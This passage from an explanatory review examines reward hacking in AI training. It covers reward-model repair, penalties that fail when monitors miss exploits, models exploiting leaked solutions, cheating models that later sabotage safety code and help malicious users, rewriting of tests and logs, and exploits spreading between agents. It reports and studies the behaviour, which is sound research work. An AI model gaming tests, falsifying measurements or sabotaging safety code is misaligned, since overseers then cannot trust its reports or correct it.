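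Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that favored replies without the listed habits to the original 30,000 and repeated the training. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and the habits that emerged were mostly different. This is close to what Arbital's argument predicts, although the new reward model may simply have had new errors. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for the original.

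How well a penalty works also depends on detecting the exploit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six small environments where a monitor catches only some versions of an exploit, and penalties fail to suppress the versions it misses. The researchers tuned the environments to behave this way, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

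Developers can sometimes remove the exploit. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models found leaked reference solutions in 12 percent of all attempts at one set of coding tasks and in 43 percent of the rewarded attempts. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. This works like a hard constraint, but it covers only the leaks they noticed.

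Models that learn exploits on one kind of task may also misbehave on others. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. One possible remedy is to teach the model that cheating is compatible with good behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking this way, and concluded that this doesn't protect against the wider misbehavior.

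### What else the models omit

The formal models let an agent change the outcome but not the measurement of the violation, whereas coding agents can often change both. Wang and colleagues list rewritten tests and altered logs among the ways models exploit their environment. Suppose the click-maximizing recommender has to keep measured quality at 5 or above, which reduces its clicks by 1.34, from 10 to 8.66. If falsifying the measurement would lose it fewer than 1.34 clicks, it will do so and let quality fall to 0. Under the plain shortfall penalty, escaping the penalty is worth 1.06 clicks at a weight of 0.3 and 1.34 at any weight above 0.577, so raising the weight can make tampering more attractive. Protecting the measurement does more good, and Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping test files read-only and checking for edits.

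The models also assume that the designer has sound judgment. Gao and colleagues note that their gold model omits cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even experts may disagree about quality. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' answers with a shared rubric.

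Revising the objective step by step can fail if the person misjudges the current state. In the earlier example, the state was (9, 4, 1), and the person correctly chose to raise well-being. If the person thinks well-being is 8 instead of 1, it seems better to raise quality. An agent that raises quality by reducing well-being then ends at (9, 4.36, 0), and true utility falls from 14 to 13.36. A recommender can make such mistakes more likely because, as Maier and colleagues note, its suggestions change the behavior of the people it learns from.

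Most of the models contain only one agent. If a lake can absorb 8 units of waste and two factories each discharge their limit of 5, the lake receives 10 even though both comply. Agents may also copy one another's exploits, so a patch that works on one agent in isolation may fail when that agent works alongside others that have already found a way around it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies such copying with prompts that range from inviting reward hacks to forbidding them.

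### Limits or poor guides?

On one reading, the formal models describe limits that trained systems approach as they become more capable. The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments supports this, as do the new habits that emerged after Baldo and colleagues repaired their reward model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, reports exploit rates of 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. The review calls this suggestive but does not infer an effect of model size from differences between models, which also vary in their training and prompts.

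On the other reading, the formal models are poor guides because they leave out how a system was trained. In the puzzle experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always received the same reinforcement learning with the same reward. It tampered almost always or almost never, depending on whether 1.2 percent of its earlier training examples contained cheating. A theory based only on the objective predicts the same behavior in both cases. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same cheating examples but didn't learn to tamper.

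The second reading fits these experiments better, but it gives little reason to trust a patch. Two of the eight models found the exploit without any examples, and a system that searches more widely would presumably find it more often. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, exploits appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that had developed a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of size, but they compared only two sizes and thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that their formulas might break down once models could do so.
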